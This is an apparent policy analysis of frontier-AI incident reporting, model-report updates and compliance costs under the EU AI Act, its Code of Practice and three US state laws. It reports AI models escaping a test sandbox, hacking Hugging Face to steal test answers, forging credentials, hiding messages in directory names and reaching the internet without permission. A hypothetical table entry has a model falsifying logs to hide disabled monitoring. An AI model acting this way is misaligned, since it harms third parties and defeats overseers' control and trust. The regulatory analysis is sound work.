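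Until the negotiators publish a text, nobody can tell which state AI laws the draft would override. Large developers should therefore prepare the disclosure statements due in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027 as if Congress will not act.

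## Reporting incidents and model changes after release

After release, a developer must tell the authorities if its model contributes to serious harm and keep its risk report accurate as the model changes. The EU and the states define a reportable incident so differently that many events count under only one regime.

### What counts as an incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

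- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Article 55 doesn't give a number of days.

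The Commission has explained the four outcomes in draft guidance for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, which are covered by a separate reporting duty under Article 73 (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The same definition applies to general-purpose models, so the guidance is also useful to their providers. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, an infringement of fundamental rights is reportable only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale, as a discriminatory recruitment tool might.

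The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, the theft of model weights, and a model copying its own weights out of the company. A provider that hasn't signed the Code could argue that a breach counts only if it leads to one of the Act's four outcomes.

The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The Illinois General Assembly's text lists four kinds:

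- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

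The table applies both definitions to some invented events.

| Event | Reportable under the Code? | Reportable in the three states? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a model to attack a hospital, and one patient dies | Yes | No, because the developer kept control of the model and the harm is far below the catastrophic level |
| A thief copies the weights, and nobody is hurt | Yes | No |
| A recruitment tool built on the model rejects thousands of applicants because of their background | Yes | No |
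| A model escapes its developer's control and slightly injures one person | Probably not, unless it also caused a serious breach | Yes |
| A model used in-house falsifies its logs to hide that it has switched off monitoring | Probably not, if nobody is harmed | Yes, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The state definition leaves out too much. A thief who has copied the weights can remove the model's refusals and use it for years, but the developer doesn't have to report the theft until somebody is injured. By then the authorities will probably already know about the harm.

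### Deadlines

In the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the Code's incident-reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. The states set one general deadline and a shorter one for emergencies.

| Rules | Event | First report due within | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
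| Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| Code | Death | 10 days | The same |
| Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days | The same |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
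| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |

If an event fits several rows, the developer should meet the shortest deadline. The Code allows less time for a breach than for a death, presumably because a breach may still be spreading and the authorities can help stop it.

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. In Illinois, it starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. The enacted Illinois text applies this duty to every frontier developer, although BillTrack50's summary limits it to large frontier developers.

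The 24-hour rule is weaker than it looks, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require that someone has already been harmed. If the large developer learned that criminals were about to use its model to poison a water supply, the rule wouldn't require it to warn anyone, though it should still call the police.

The small developer has to follow only the EU rules. Illinois encourages companies to report incidents involving models below its compute threshold, but doesn't require them to.

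### The first report and the follow-ups

A signatory's first report must contain, to the best of its knowledge:

1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events
4. which model was involved
5. what material shows the model's involvement
6. what the signatory has done or plans to do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do

The signatory can leave two further items for later reports. One is a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The other is any related pattern found in its monitoring, such as earlier near misses.

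Suppose that on Monday, 4 October 2027, a Spanish logistics company tells the large developer that attackers have taken over the company's network and that it has found traces of an AI agent. On 6 October, the developer finds in its logs that an account used the model to scan the company's network. It doesn't know whether the model also broke in.

The developer can't wait until it is certain, because the deadlines also apply if a signatory suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the breach. The first report is therefore due by 11 October. The developer could write: "Our model scanned the network. We suspect, but have not confirmed, that it also found the way in. We are comparing our logs with the company's." Under the Code, signatories must record which information they don't yet have, and a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

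If the incident is still unresolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, in this case by 8 November. Its final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. If the company regains control of its network on 15 November and the developer has closed the route the attackers used by then, the final report is due by 14 January 2028. The Code doesn't define when an incident is resolved, so the developer should explain in its first report when it will treat the incident as resolved. It must keep its records for at least five years.

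The developer doesn't have to report this attack to any of the three states, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Even when a report is due, Illinois asks for little more than the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to.

Developers also have to look for incidents. Signatories review sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and tell customers how to report problems. Someone at the large developer should therefore compare news of major cyberattacks with the company's own logs.

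### What OpenAI disclosed about Hugging Face, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates relevant to reporting. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. A security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own systems on 19 July, and the next day it connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

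If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, the Code's five-day deadline fell on 25 July. Foo reported on 31 July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that a Commission official said OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before they became public. On that account, OpenAI met the deadline days early, although the official didn't say whether its notice contained everything the Code requires in a first report.

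Others in Brussels had a different impression. "We learned of it from a corporate blog," said Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, according to The Next Web. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained of Europe's "silence" on 30 July, Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

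Both accounts can be true, because the Commission and the Parliament are separate institutions. The Code requires signatories to report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, but not to the Parliament. The AI Office also has to protect confidential information. Benifei's complaint is therefore better directed at the rules than at OpenAI. The Commission could have avoided some of the criticism by confirming in July that it had received a report, without publishing the contents.

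The incident also shows why follow-up reports matter. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described one of the models as a "pre-release model", which suggested that it would be released. A week later, the company clarified that the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. By 26 August, it had concluded that the prototype was mainly responsible, but that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, had reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private data into a public dataset. All three details affect whether the law required a report.

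OpenAI had an earlier warning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. Nobody outside the company was harmed in May, so it was probably a near miss rather than a serious incident. But developers should report near misses to whoever decides on incident reports, so that person can spot a pattern before it causes harm.

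### Did the AI Act require a report?

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but might not require a report of a similar incident in future.

The case for a duty to report rests mainly on Sol. OpenAI was already selling that model, so it had all of a provider's duties for it. The Code covers incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, whether the model was involved directly or indirectly. Sol played a smaller part in the break-in than the prototype did, but a marketed model was still involved in a serious cyberattack. OpenAI had also signed the Code, so it could hardly argue that cyberattacks fell outside its reporting duty.

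OpenAI could counter that the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model is placed on the market covered the whole exercise, and that Sol's presence was incidental. This argument is weak for Sol, which was already on sale, but much stronger for the prototype.

If OpenAI had run the same test with the prototype alone, the harm to Hugging Face could have been almost identical, but there would have been no marketed model to base the duty on. The duty would then have depended on whether OpenAI's internal use of the prototype counted as placing it on the market. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use such as this testing might count, and that it would assess each incident separately.

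Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied, "That is not enough for legal certainty." He wants the Commission to clarify its reading as soon as possible, and says the Act would need an update if the exemption covers models that escape from tests. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

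Uuk's reading would produce the more sensible result, since an attack does the same harm whether or not the model has been placed on the market. But the exemption depends on market placement, not on where the harm occurs. Changing the Act, as Lagodinsky suggests, would be slower but much safer to rely on in court.

In the meantime, the large developer should report an escape from a test as if the Act covered it. Filing a report that wasn't required takes some staff time and invites questions, but failing to file one could lead to a fine if the Commission's view prevails. The developer can state in the report that it doesn't accept that the duty applies.

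Regulators can ask extensive follow-up questions. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Thorough incident reports would have answered most of the first three questions.

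### Did the state laws require a report?

Only California's law was in force in July 2026, but the answer would be the same in all three states. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably didn't have to report. Nobody was injured and the damage was far from catastrophic, so only the fourth kind of incident, deception by the model, could apply. It has three elements:

- *Deception against the developer.* The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, without trying to mislead anyone.
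- *Outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour.* This was probably true. The test measured hacking skill on set tasks, and OpenAI didn't design it to make models attack a real company.
- *A materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to show, because the actual harm was so far from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

They wrote in July, before OpenAI published its full findings in August. Those findings strengthen the case on the first element, because they describe agents forging administrator credentials and hiding messages in directory names. The third element is also harder to deny, since OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". But a developer that wanted to avoid reporting would still have a respectable legal argument.

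A developer has to answer difficult questions about deception and risk before it knows whether it must report, even though reports are supposed to help answer them. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report model theft and loss of control even if nobody is harmed, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. The first report could be a simple notice, and the developer could add details after dealing with the emergency.

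A broader duty would produce more reports, and a state agency with few AI experts might struggle to pick out the important ones. "Unexpected" is also hard to define. But these objections don't apply to theft or loss of control, which are rare and serious enough to report every time. Mandatory reports would also be fairer, because at present a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet.

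### Victims outside the EU and the United States

Suppose that in June 2027 one of the large developer's agents breaks into the data portal of a public health insurer in Australia, and the developer does not tell the Australian government until September.

The Code's five-day deadline would start only when the developer became aware of its model's involvement, so a gap of at least two months doesn't by itself show how long the developer had known without reporting it. The Code also wouldn't help Australia directly, because signatories report to authorities in the EU. The American state laws require reports to American agencies. A developer can therefore comply with all four sets of rules without telling the government whose system its model broke into.

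The large developer's own list of people to notify should include the victim of a break-in and, if the system is a public one, the victim's government. The developer could promise to contact them within 24 hours of confirming the break-in, even if it can't yet explain the cause. The victim needs to change its passwords and check for stolen data long before it needs a root cause analysis.

### When the Model Report needs an update

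An incident can also undermine the argument in the developer's Model Report. Under the Code, a signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. Examples include:

- one of the conditions listed in the report has come true
- the model's abilities, behaviour or tools have changed materially, for instance through further training or more computing power per task
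- customers have started using the model in materially different ways
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one
- better test methods suggest that the original assessment was wrong

A developer may therefore have to revise its report because of a competitor's accident. Suppose the large developer had argued that its hacking tests were safe because the models could reach only an internal server for installing software. OpenAI's models got out through such a server, so the large developer would have had to check its own server and, if it found the same weakness, rewrite that part of its argument.

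A developer that deliberately changes a model must complete a new risk assessment and update the report before it makes the change available on the market. For changes it didn't plan, such as a customer inventing a powerful new tool, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to do this. In both cases it must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it, with a version number, a date and a changelog. The extension of up to 15 business days for a first report is also available for updates.

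A signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. The signatory can skip this update if the model's abilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk. The six-month rule covers minor updates that might each be too small to undermine the justification but together could make the model noticeably more dangerous.

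"Most capable" here means the most capable of the signatory's own models, so the rule also applies to the small developer. If the developer delivers its first Model Report on 1 July 2027, it must provide an update by 1 January 2028, unless it has left the model unchanged or another exception applies.

### Substantially modified models in the states

SB 53 requires a new transparency report before or at the release of a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. It doesn't define the phrase, but a large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough. New York and Illinois take the same approach.

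This lets developers adapt the definition to their products, but also lets them choose a convenient one. A developer that counted only changes to the weights could add tools, memory and weeks of unsupervised running time without ever publishing a new report. A better definition would depend on test results. For example, the large developer could define a version as substantially modified if any change, including one to its tools or running time, moves a test result past one of the framework's limits or raises it by half.

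Illinois has an additional gap. Because its framework duty starts a year after its duty to publish transparency reports, the law doesn't require large developers to publish their criteria during 2027. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework in any of the three states, so they have to judge for themselves what "substantially" means.

### An update that adds memory and longer runs

The large developer delivered its Model Report on 7 June 2027. On 1 December it wants to launch an update that lets the model work alone for up to a week, instead of a day, and keep notes between sessions. The weights stay the same. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

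The developer first checks the conditions in its Model Report. One of them was that new tools raise the model's success rate on simulated company networks above 10%. The developer has since built 100 new networks, and it gives each version two attempts per network. The old version, limited to a day, succeeds in 15 of 200 attempts, or 7.5%, close to the original 7%. With a week and its notes, the model succeeds in 28 of 200, or 14%. The 95% interval for that 14% is roughly 9% to 20%, allowing for the correlation between attempts on the same network.

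The condition has come true, so the developer has to revise its argument. In the original report, a criminal group with 100 attempts had about a 7% chance of at least one break-in, assuming that 1% of attempts got past the safeguards. With the new success rate, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.14)^100 ≈ 13%.

Even this figure may be too low, because the 1% came from tests of shorter sessions. Over a week, an attacker can split a forbidden task into many steps that each look harmless to a filter. The outside team therefore has to repeat its 300 attempts to get past the safeguards, using week-long sessions.

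Longer runs also give the model more time to misbehave on its own. If it exceeds its instructions in 0.1% of day-long runs, and the risk is the same each day, it would do so in about 0.7% of week-long runs. The developer has to test for this separately, since a filter that stops criminals may not detect a model that exceeds its instructions while doing legitimate work.

If the developer allows 20 business days for testing, which is suitable for most tests under the Code, and starts on 1 November, it finishes on 26 November. It then has two working days to complete the updated report before the launch. If it confirms the report on 30 November, the AI Office must receive it by 7 December. The six-month update is due the same day, so one document can serve both purposes. But customers may have been using the new version for almost a week before the regulator can read why the developer considers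 it safe.

In the three states, whether the update is a substantial modification depends on the developer's own definition. Under the definition based on results, it is one, because the success rate has passed the 10% limit for tier 3. The developer must therefore publish a new transparency report by 1 December. If its framework counted only changes to the weights, it would not have to publish anything.

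If a customer had built the memory tool instead, the developer would still have to update its Model Report once it learned of the higher success rate. It wouldn't need a new transparency report, because it wouldn't have released a modified model.

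## What the process costs and where smaller firms struggle

The EU has no official estimate of what complying with the AI Act costs providers of general-purpose models. When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, its impact assessment covered high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Parliament and the member states added the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, without a new assessment.

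The Commission's 2021 estimates are a poor guide to the cost of compliance for a frontier model. The Commission multiplied the time each task would take by typical wages and arrived at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system costing about €170,000, or about 4% of the system's price. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. It makes little sense to apply the same 4% to a €13 million training run, which would give about €0.5 million, because documenting a recruitment tool has little in common with testing whether a model can help someone make a virus.

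The largest developers seem to find the state laws manageable. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill, including its audits, and Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes this as a sign that they don't expect compliance to be onerous. Their support doesn't show how hard compliance would be for a firm with 120 staff.

### A budget for the two developers

Without good published figures, the best substitute is a budget whose assumptions readers can change. The budget here covers a new model up to release and for a year afterwards. It leaves out the technical documentation, copyright policy and training summary, which every provider needs anyway. It assumes that a month of a specialist's time costs the small developer €15,000 and the large one €30,000, with an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro. Prices and staff numbers without a cited source are invented.

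Classification is cheap unless the firm contests the result. The small developer needs two months of staff time and €20,000 of legal advice to notify the Commission. If the developer argues that its model poses no systemic risk, it could need four months and €140,000. The large developer spends €0.2 million to €1 million on legal work for the EU and the three states.

Writing the framework and setting up its governance takes the small developer 4 to 12 months of staff time and the large developer 60 to 240, because the large developer needs an independent risk executive and an audit team.

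Evaluation takes staff time and computing. The small developer spends three months of staff time on each of the Code's four named risks if it can adapt public tests, and eight months if it has to build its own. The large developer puts 20 people on testing for six months, or 100 people for a year.

Computing for short tests costs little. In 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that compares AI agents, ran 21,730 attempts with nine models for about $40,000, or less than $2 each. Long attempts cost more. At $2 per chip-hour, a server with eight H100 chips costs $384 a day, so each day-long attempt costs $24 if the server runs 16 at once. With some overhead, the small developer might pay €2 for each of 8,000 short attempts or €25 for each of 20,000 long ones. The large developer makes 40,000 attempts at €25 each, or 200,000 at €250 each with a bigger model and longer runs.

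The cost of external evaluators is the hardest to estimate because the market for them barely exists. METR has not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, finds that most of the institutions needed to assess models don't exist yet. One public price is from the AI Office, which in 2025 offered about €9 million for outside help with AI safety across six contracts, including one for the European Commission's evaluation of AI agents. The average of €1.5 million per contract covers several years' work, so it is only a loose guide to the cost of testing one model. The budget's assumed cost is €50,000 to €250,000 per risk for the small developer and €250,000 to €2.5 million for the large one.

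Protecting the weights could be the small developer's largest expense or cost it almost nothing, depending on the Code's waiver for models weaker than the best open ones. If the waiver applies, documenting that takes no more than two months of staff time. Otherwise the firm needs perhaps five engineers for a year and €600,000 of equipment and testing. The large developer employs either 50 engineers for this work or 300 with €90 million of equipment.

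Report writing takes 3 to 10 months of staff time at the small developer and 24 to 120 at the large one, which has more reports to write. After release, both firms must monitor the model, update the report and answer the regulator. They also need somebody on call at weekends, because the Code allows only two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The work after release takes 6 to 24 months of staff time at the small developer and 120 to 600 at the large one.

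| Cost in € million | Small, low | Small, high | Large, low | Large, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and legal advice | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Framework and governance | 0.06 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Evaluation staff | 0.18 | 0.48 | 3.6 | 36.0 |
| Evaluation computing | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 50.0 |
| External evaluators | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Security of the weights | 0.03 | 1.50 | 18.0 | 198.0 |
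| Reports | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| Monitoring, incidents and questions | 0.09 | 0.36 | 3.6 | 18.0 |
| Total | 0.68 | 4.37 | 29.9 | 323.8 |
| Share of annual revenue | 1.7% | 10.9% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Share of the training run's cost | 5% | 33% | 1% | 13% |

The small developer's training run took about 7.6 million chip-hours, which cost $15 million, or €13 million. At the same price and efficiency, the large developer's run would have cost about €2.4 billion, though newer chips would lower that. Both firms also pay for researchers, data and failed experiments, so compliance is a smaller share of their total development budget than of the final run's cost.

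Security accounts for about 60% of the large developer's total costs, and the firm would buy much of it anyway to protect an asset worth billions. Excluding security, the large developer's costs fall to between 0.1% and 1.3% of revenue, while the small developer's are still 1.6% to 7.2%.

Staffing may limit the small developer more than money does. In the low case it needs the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, which it can manage. In the high case it needs the equivalent of twelve, a tenth of its workforce. These include experts in biology and hacking, whom it would have to recruit for a few months' work.

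### Fixed costs and the cost of delay

Small firms pay a larger share because some costs barely depend on size. If a firm has yearly revenue R, fixed costs F and other costs that grow in proportion to revenue at a rate v, then

compliance cost / revenue = F / R + v.

With fixed costs of €0.5 million, F / R is 1.25% for the small developer and 0.005% for the large one.

The notice, the design of the tests and the basic report are mostly fixed costs per model. A framework and a set of simulated company networks are fixed costs per firm, because the firm can reuse them for its next model. A developer that releases four models a year therefore spreads these per-firm costs over more models than a developer that releases one. The cost of monitoring grows with the number of users, and the computing bill grows with the size of the model and the length of each attempt.

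Delay can cost more than all the paperwork. If the small developer expects its new model to bring in €10 million of gross profit a year, waiting four weeks for test results would cost it up to €0.8 million. If the large developer expects €2.5 billion, the same wait would cost it up to €190 million, more than six times its entire low budget. These are upper limits, because existing customers keep paying for the old model and the firm can finish the product while testers work. A well-planned evaluation may delay the release by only a few days.

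Federal law could add another kind of delay. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. A legal wait wouldn't delay sales, but it would slow research at any company that relies heavily on its own models.

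### Fines and relief for small firms

The small developer's maximum EU fine is €15 million, or 37.5% of its revenue, compared with 3% of revenue for the large developer. The AI Act protects small firms from disproportionate fines only in Article 99, which covers AI systems and sets a small firm's maximum at the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of revenue. Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, uses the higher of the two for firms of any size. Under Article 99's rule, the small developer's maximum would be €1.2 million.

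The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it is very unlikely to fine this firm €15 million for a late report. But the firm's lenders and investors still have to consider that maximum.

In California, amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly. The cut makes little difference to start-ups, because the penalties apply to large frontier developers, for which even $10 million would be a minor expense.

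The Code's relief for small firms mainly reduces management and writing work. Under its recitals, in the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, small firms "may be exempted from some reporting commitments". Even if the small developer could skip its framework and reports entirely, which it can't, it would save only 8% to 16% of the budget. Evaluation and external evaluators account for about half of the budget, and the Code offers small firms no general exemption from either.

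A small developer would also lose the lighter terms if a large corporation bought most of its shares, because EU rules would then count the corporation's staff and revenue when measuring the developer's size.

The EU's 2026 simplification law, the AI Omnibus, didn't help smaller firms that develop frontier models. The Commission's proposal extended some simplified rules to 8,250 companies slightly too big to count as small, but the changes mostly concern AI systems rather than models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that the final law left the duties for models with systemic risk unchanged.

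### How many models and firms the thresholds catch

By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP (both 90% intervals). The forecast is based on growth in computing capacity and how developers divide it among models.

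There are fewer firms than covered models, since one developer may have several, but the number of firms is harder to find out. The Code's drafters assumed 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates of hundreds of models within a few years. If there were 200 covered models, five per provider, there would be 40 providers, and many would resemble the small developer more than OpenAI.

The revenue test in the three state laws limits the number of large frontier developers, no matter how many models cross the compute threshold. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law has a similar test, and The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* also describes the proposal's reach as small.

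### Sacks, Amodei and the 10^25 threshold

In late 2026, the EU's threshold became the subject of a dispute in the US. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, objected to a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among the most prominent supporters of binding federal rules.

In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for independent testing of frontier models, with a government power to block a release. He compares the models to cars, airplanes and drugs. He thinks transparency was the right policy in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear and detailed rules might have created pointless work while missing the real risks. He believes those risks are now clear, and cites the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. He also accepts that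 regulators "often lack the information needed to make the right decisions".

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that the 10^25 compute threshold comes from the framework the company published alongside Amodei's essay. The essay itself refers only to "a threshold of compute". In the framework, the threshold is one of two conditions. The developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

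Politico published the draft bill on 16 October. Anthropic's spokesperson said it represented the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The next day Sacks asked on X, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

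Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. He argued that leading models use about 100 times as much compute as the threshold, and that rich laboratories can absorb the costs more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The article doesn't mention the revenue and spending condition.

Sacks is right about the distance from the frontier and the effect of fixed costs. Both points are good objections to the EU's rule, which has no revenue test. They are much weaker against Anthropic's framework, which would exempt the small developer because it has €40 million in revenue and can't be spending $1 billion on research.

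A better objection, based on his word "eventually", is that the rules could come to cover ordinary software companies as training gets cheaper and these companies earn more of their revenue from AI. In a few years, a company with $600 million in AI revenue might train a customer-service model with 2×10^25 FLOP and have to follow rules meant for models that can design weapons. Congress could prevent this by raising both the revenue and compute thresholds over time.

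Amodei had already responded to the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules that hurt its smaller rivals. In August, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he wrote that the company tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". The revenue condition supports his claim.

Sacks would rely more on product liability, meaning lawsuits after a product causes harm, than on government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability costs a careful firm little, but it is least effective at deterring small firms from the largest risks. If the small developer's model contributed to $1 billion in damage, it would go bankrupt long before it had paid the victims.

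Sacks and Amodei disagree less about audits than about government power. According to ifeng Tech's account of a September Bloomberg interview, Sacks called transparency and audit standards a good idea if the auditors are truly independent of AI companies. He rejected Amodei's request for an antitrust exemption for safety talks between competitors, saying that making a product safe is a company's basic duty.

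Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's bill for being too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July based on their earlier draft. Under Anthropic's version, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The bill would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic had promised to rewrite the passage on state laws.

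At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the June proposal, outlining a law based on risk assessment, audits, evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. These measures would cost developers much more than the reports they file today, which makes it more important to get the threshold right before Congress attaches heavier duties to it.

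### What European firms want

Mistral has accepted the Code, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined the heads of dozens of other European companies in an open letter asking the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act by two years. During the 2023 negotiations, he had argued for regulating products built on models instead of the models themselves.

Small firms that build on other companies' models have different interests. Soares reported that the Digital SME Alliance called it "an uncomfortable coincidence" that the attack on Hugging Face came days before the Commission could start fining model providers. The Alliance showed no sign of wanting lighter rules for providers.

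Moving the duties from models to products wouldn't necessarily save small firms money. Suppose 500 companies build products on the small developer's model, and each spends €20,000 on safety tests because the developer hasn't done any. Together they would spend €10 million, more than twice the developer's high estimate, and none of them would have the developer's access to the training data or to a version of the model without refusals.

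### Changing who has to comply

The simplest remedy is a higher compute threshold. If the EU raised it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the small developer would save its whole budget of €0.7 million to €4.4 million. But the EU would no longer hear automatically about models between those two thresholds, and some of them could be dangerous. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP might miss some powerful models.

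A revenue threshold would protect small firms more reliably, but a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's income. Suppose a start-up with no revenue spends $900 million in a year, trains a model with 4×10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights. Neither of Anthropic's financial tests would cover the start-up, even though it used forty times the threshold amount of compute.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests deciding which companies to regulate by their total yearly spending on AI research or computing, and regulating their procedures more than individual models. This would cover a start-up that spent heavily, provided the threshold was low enough, and companies would not have to repeat fixed costs for every model. But a regulator that focused on a company's procedures could learn too little about the one model that needs attention.

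Another option is a threshold that moves with the frontier. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, a manageable number. But a model that could help someone build a biological weapon in 2027 could still do so in 2030, and a moving threshold would remove such models from supervision just as more firms became able to train them. Developers would also need to know how much compute their competitors had used.

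Anthropic (2026) expects that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense, because dangerous models may take less compute to train. Such a threshold would follow the risk more closely than one based on compute, but every firm near it would have to pay for tests just to learn whether the law applied.

The people who drafted the Code's safety chapter proposed that the Commission announce it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models. This would need no new law and would leave small developers with little to assess. But courts wouldn't have to follow the announcement, and the Commission might overlook a familiar risk that was growing because many ordinary models shared it.

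For the small developer, the best remedy would be a quick decision on its argument that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission had to decide within four weeks, the firm could spend between €50,000 and €200,000 on its argument and avoid most of the other compliance costs. The Commission would be judging the model itself instead of applying an arbitrary numerical threshold. It could make mistakes if it relied on the firm's own forecasts, so it should require new test results before release.

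### Doing the same work for less

The Code's recitals encourage providers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. Suppose building test environments takes two thirds of a small developer's evaluation staff time. If five such developers split the work equally, each would save four fifths of that time, or 53% of its evaluation staff costs (€96,000 to €256,000). To avoid trouble under competition law, they could agree on the tests without discussing prices or release dates.

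A flaw in a shared test affects every developer that uses it. If a simulated network has an unrealistic weakness, they will all misjudge their models in the same way. If the questions leak into training data, the test stops being reliable for all of them at once. Each firm should therefore keep some private tasks and do its own open-ended testing.

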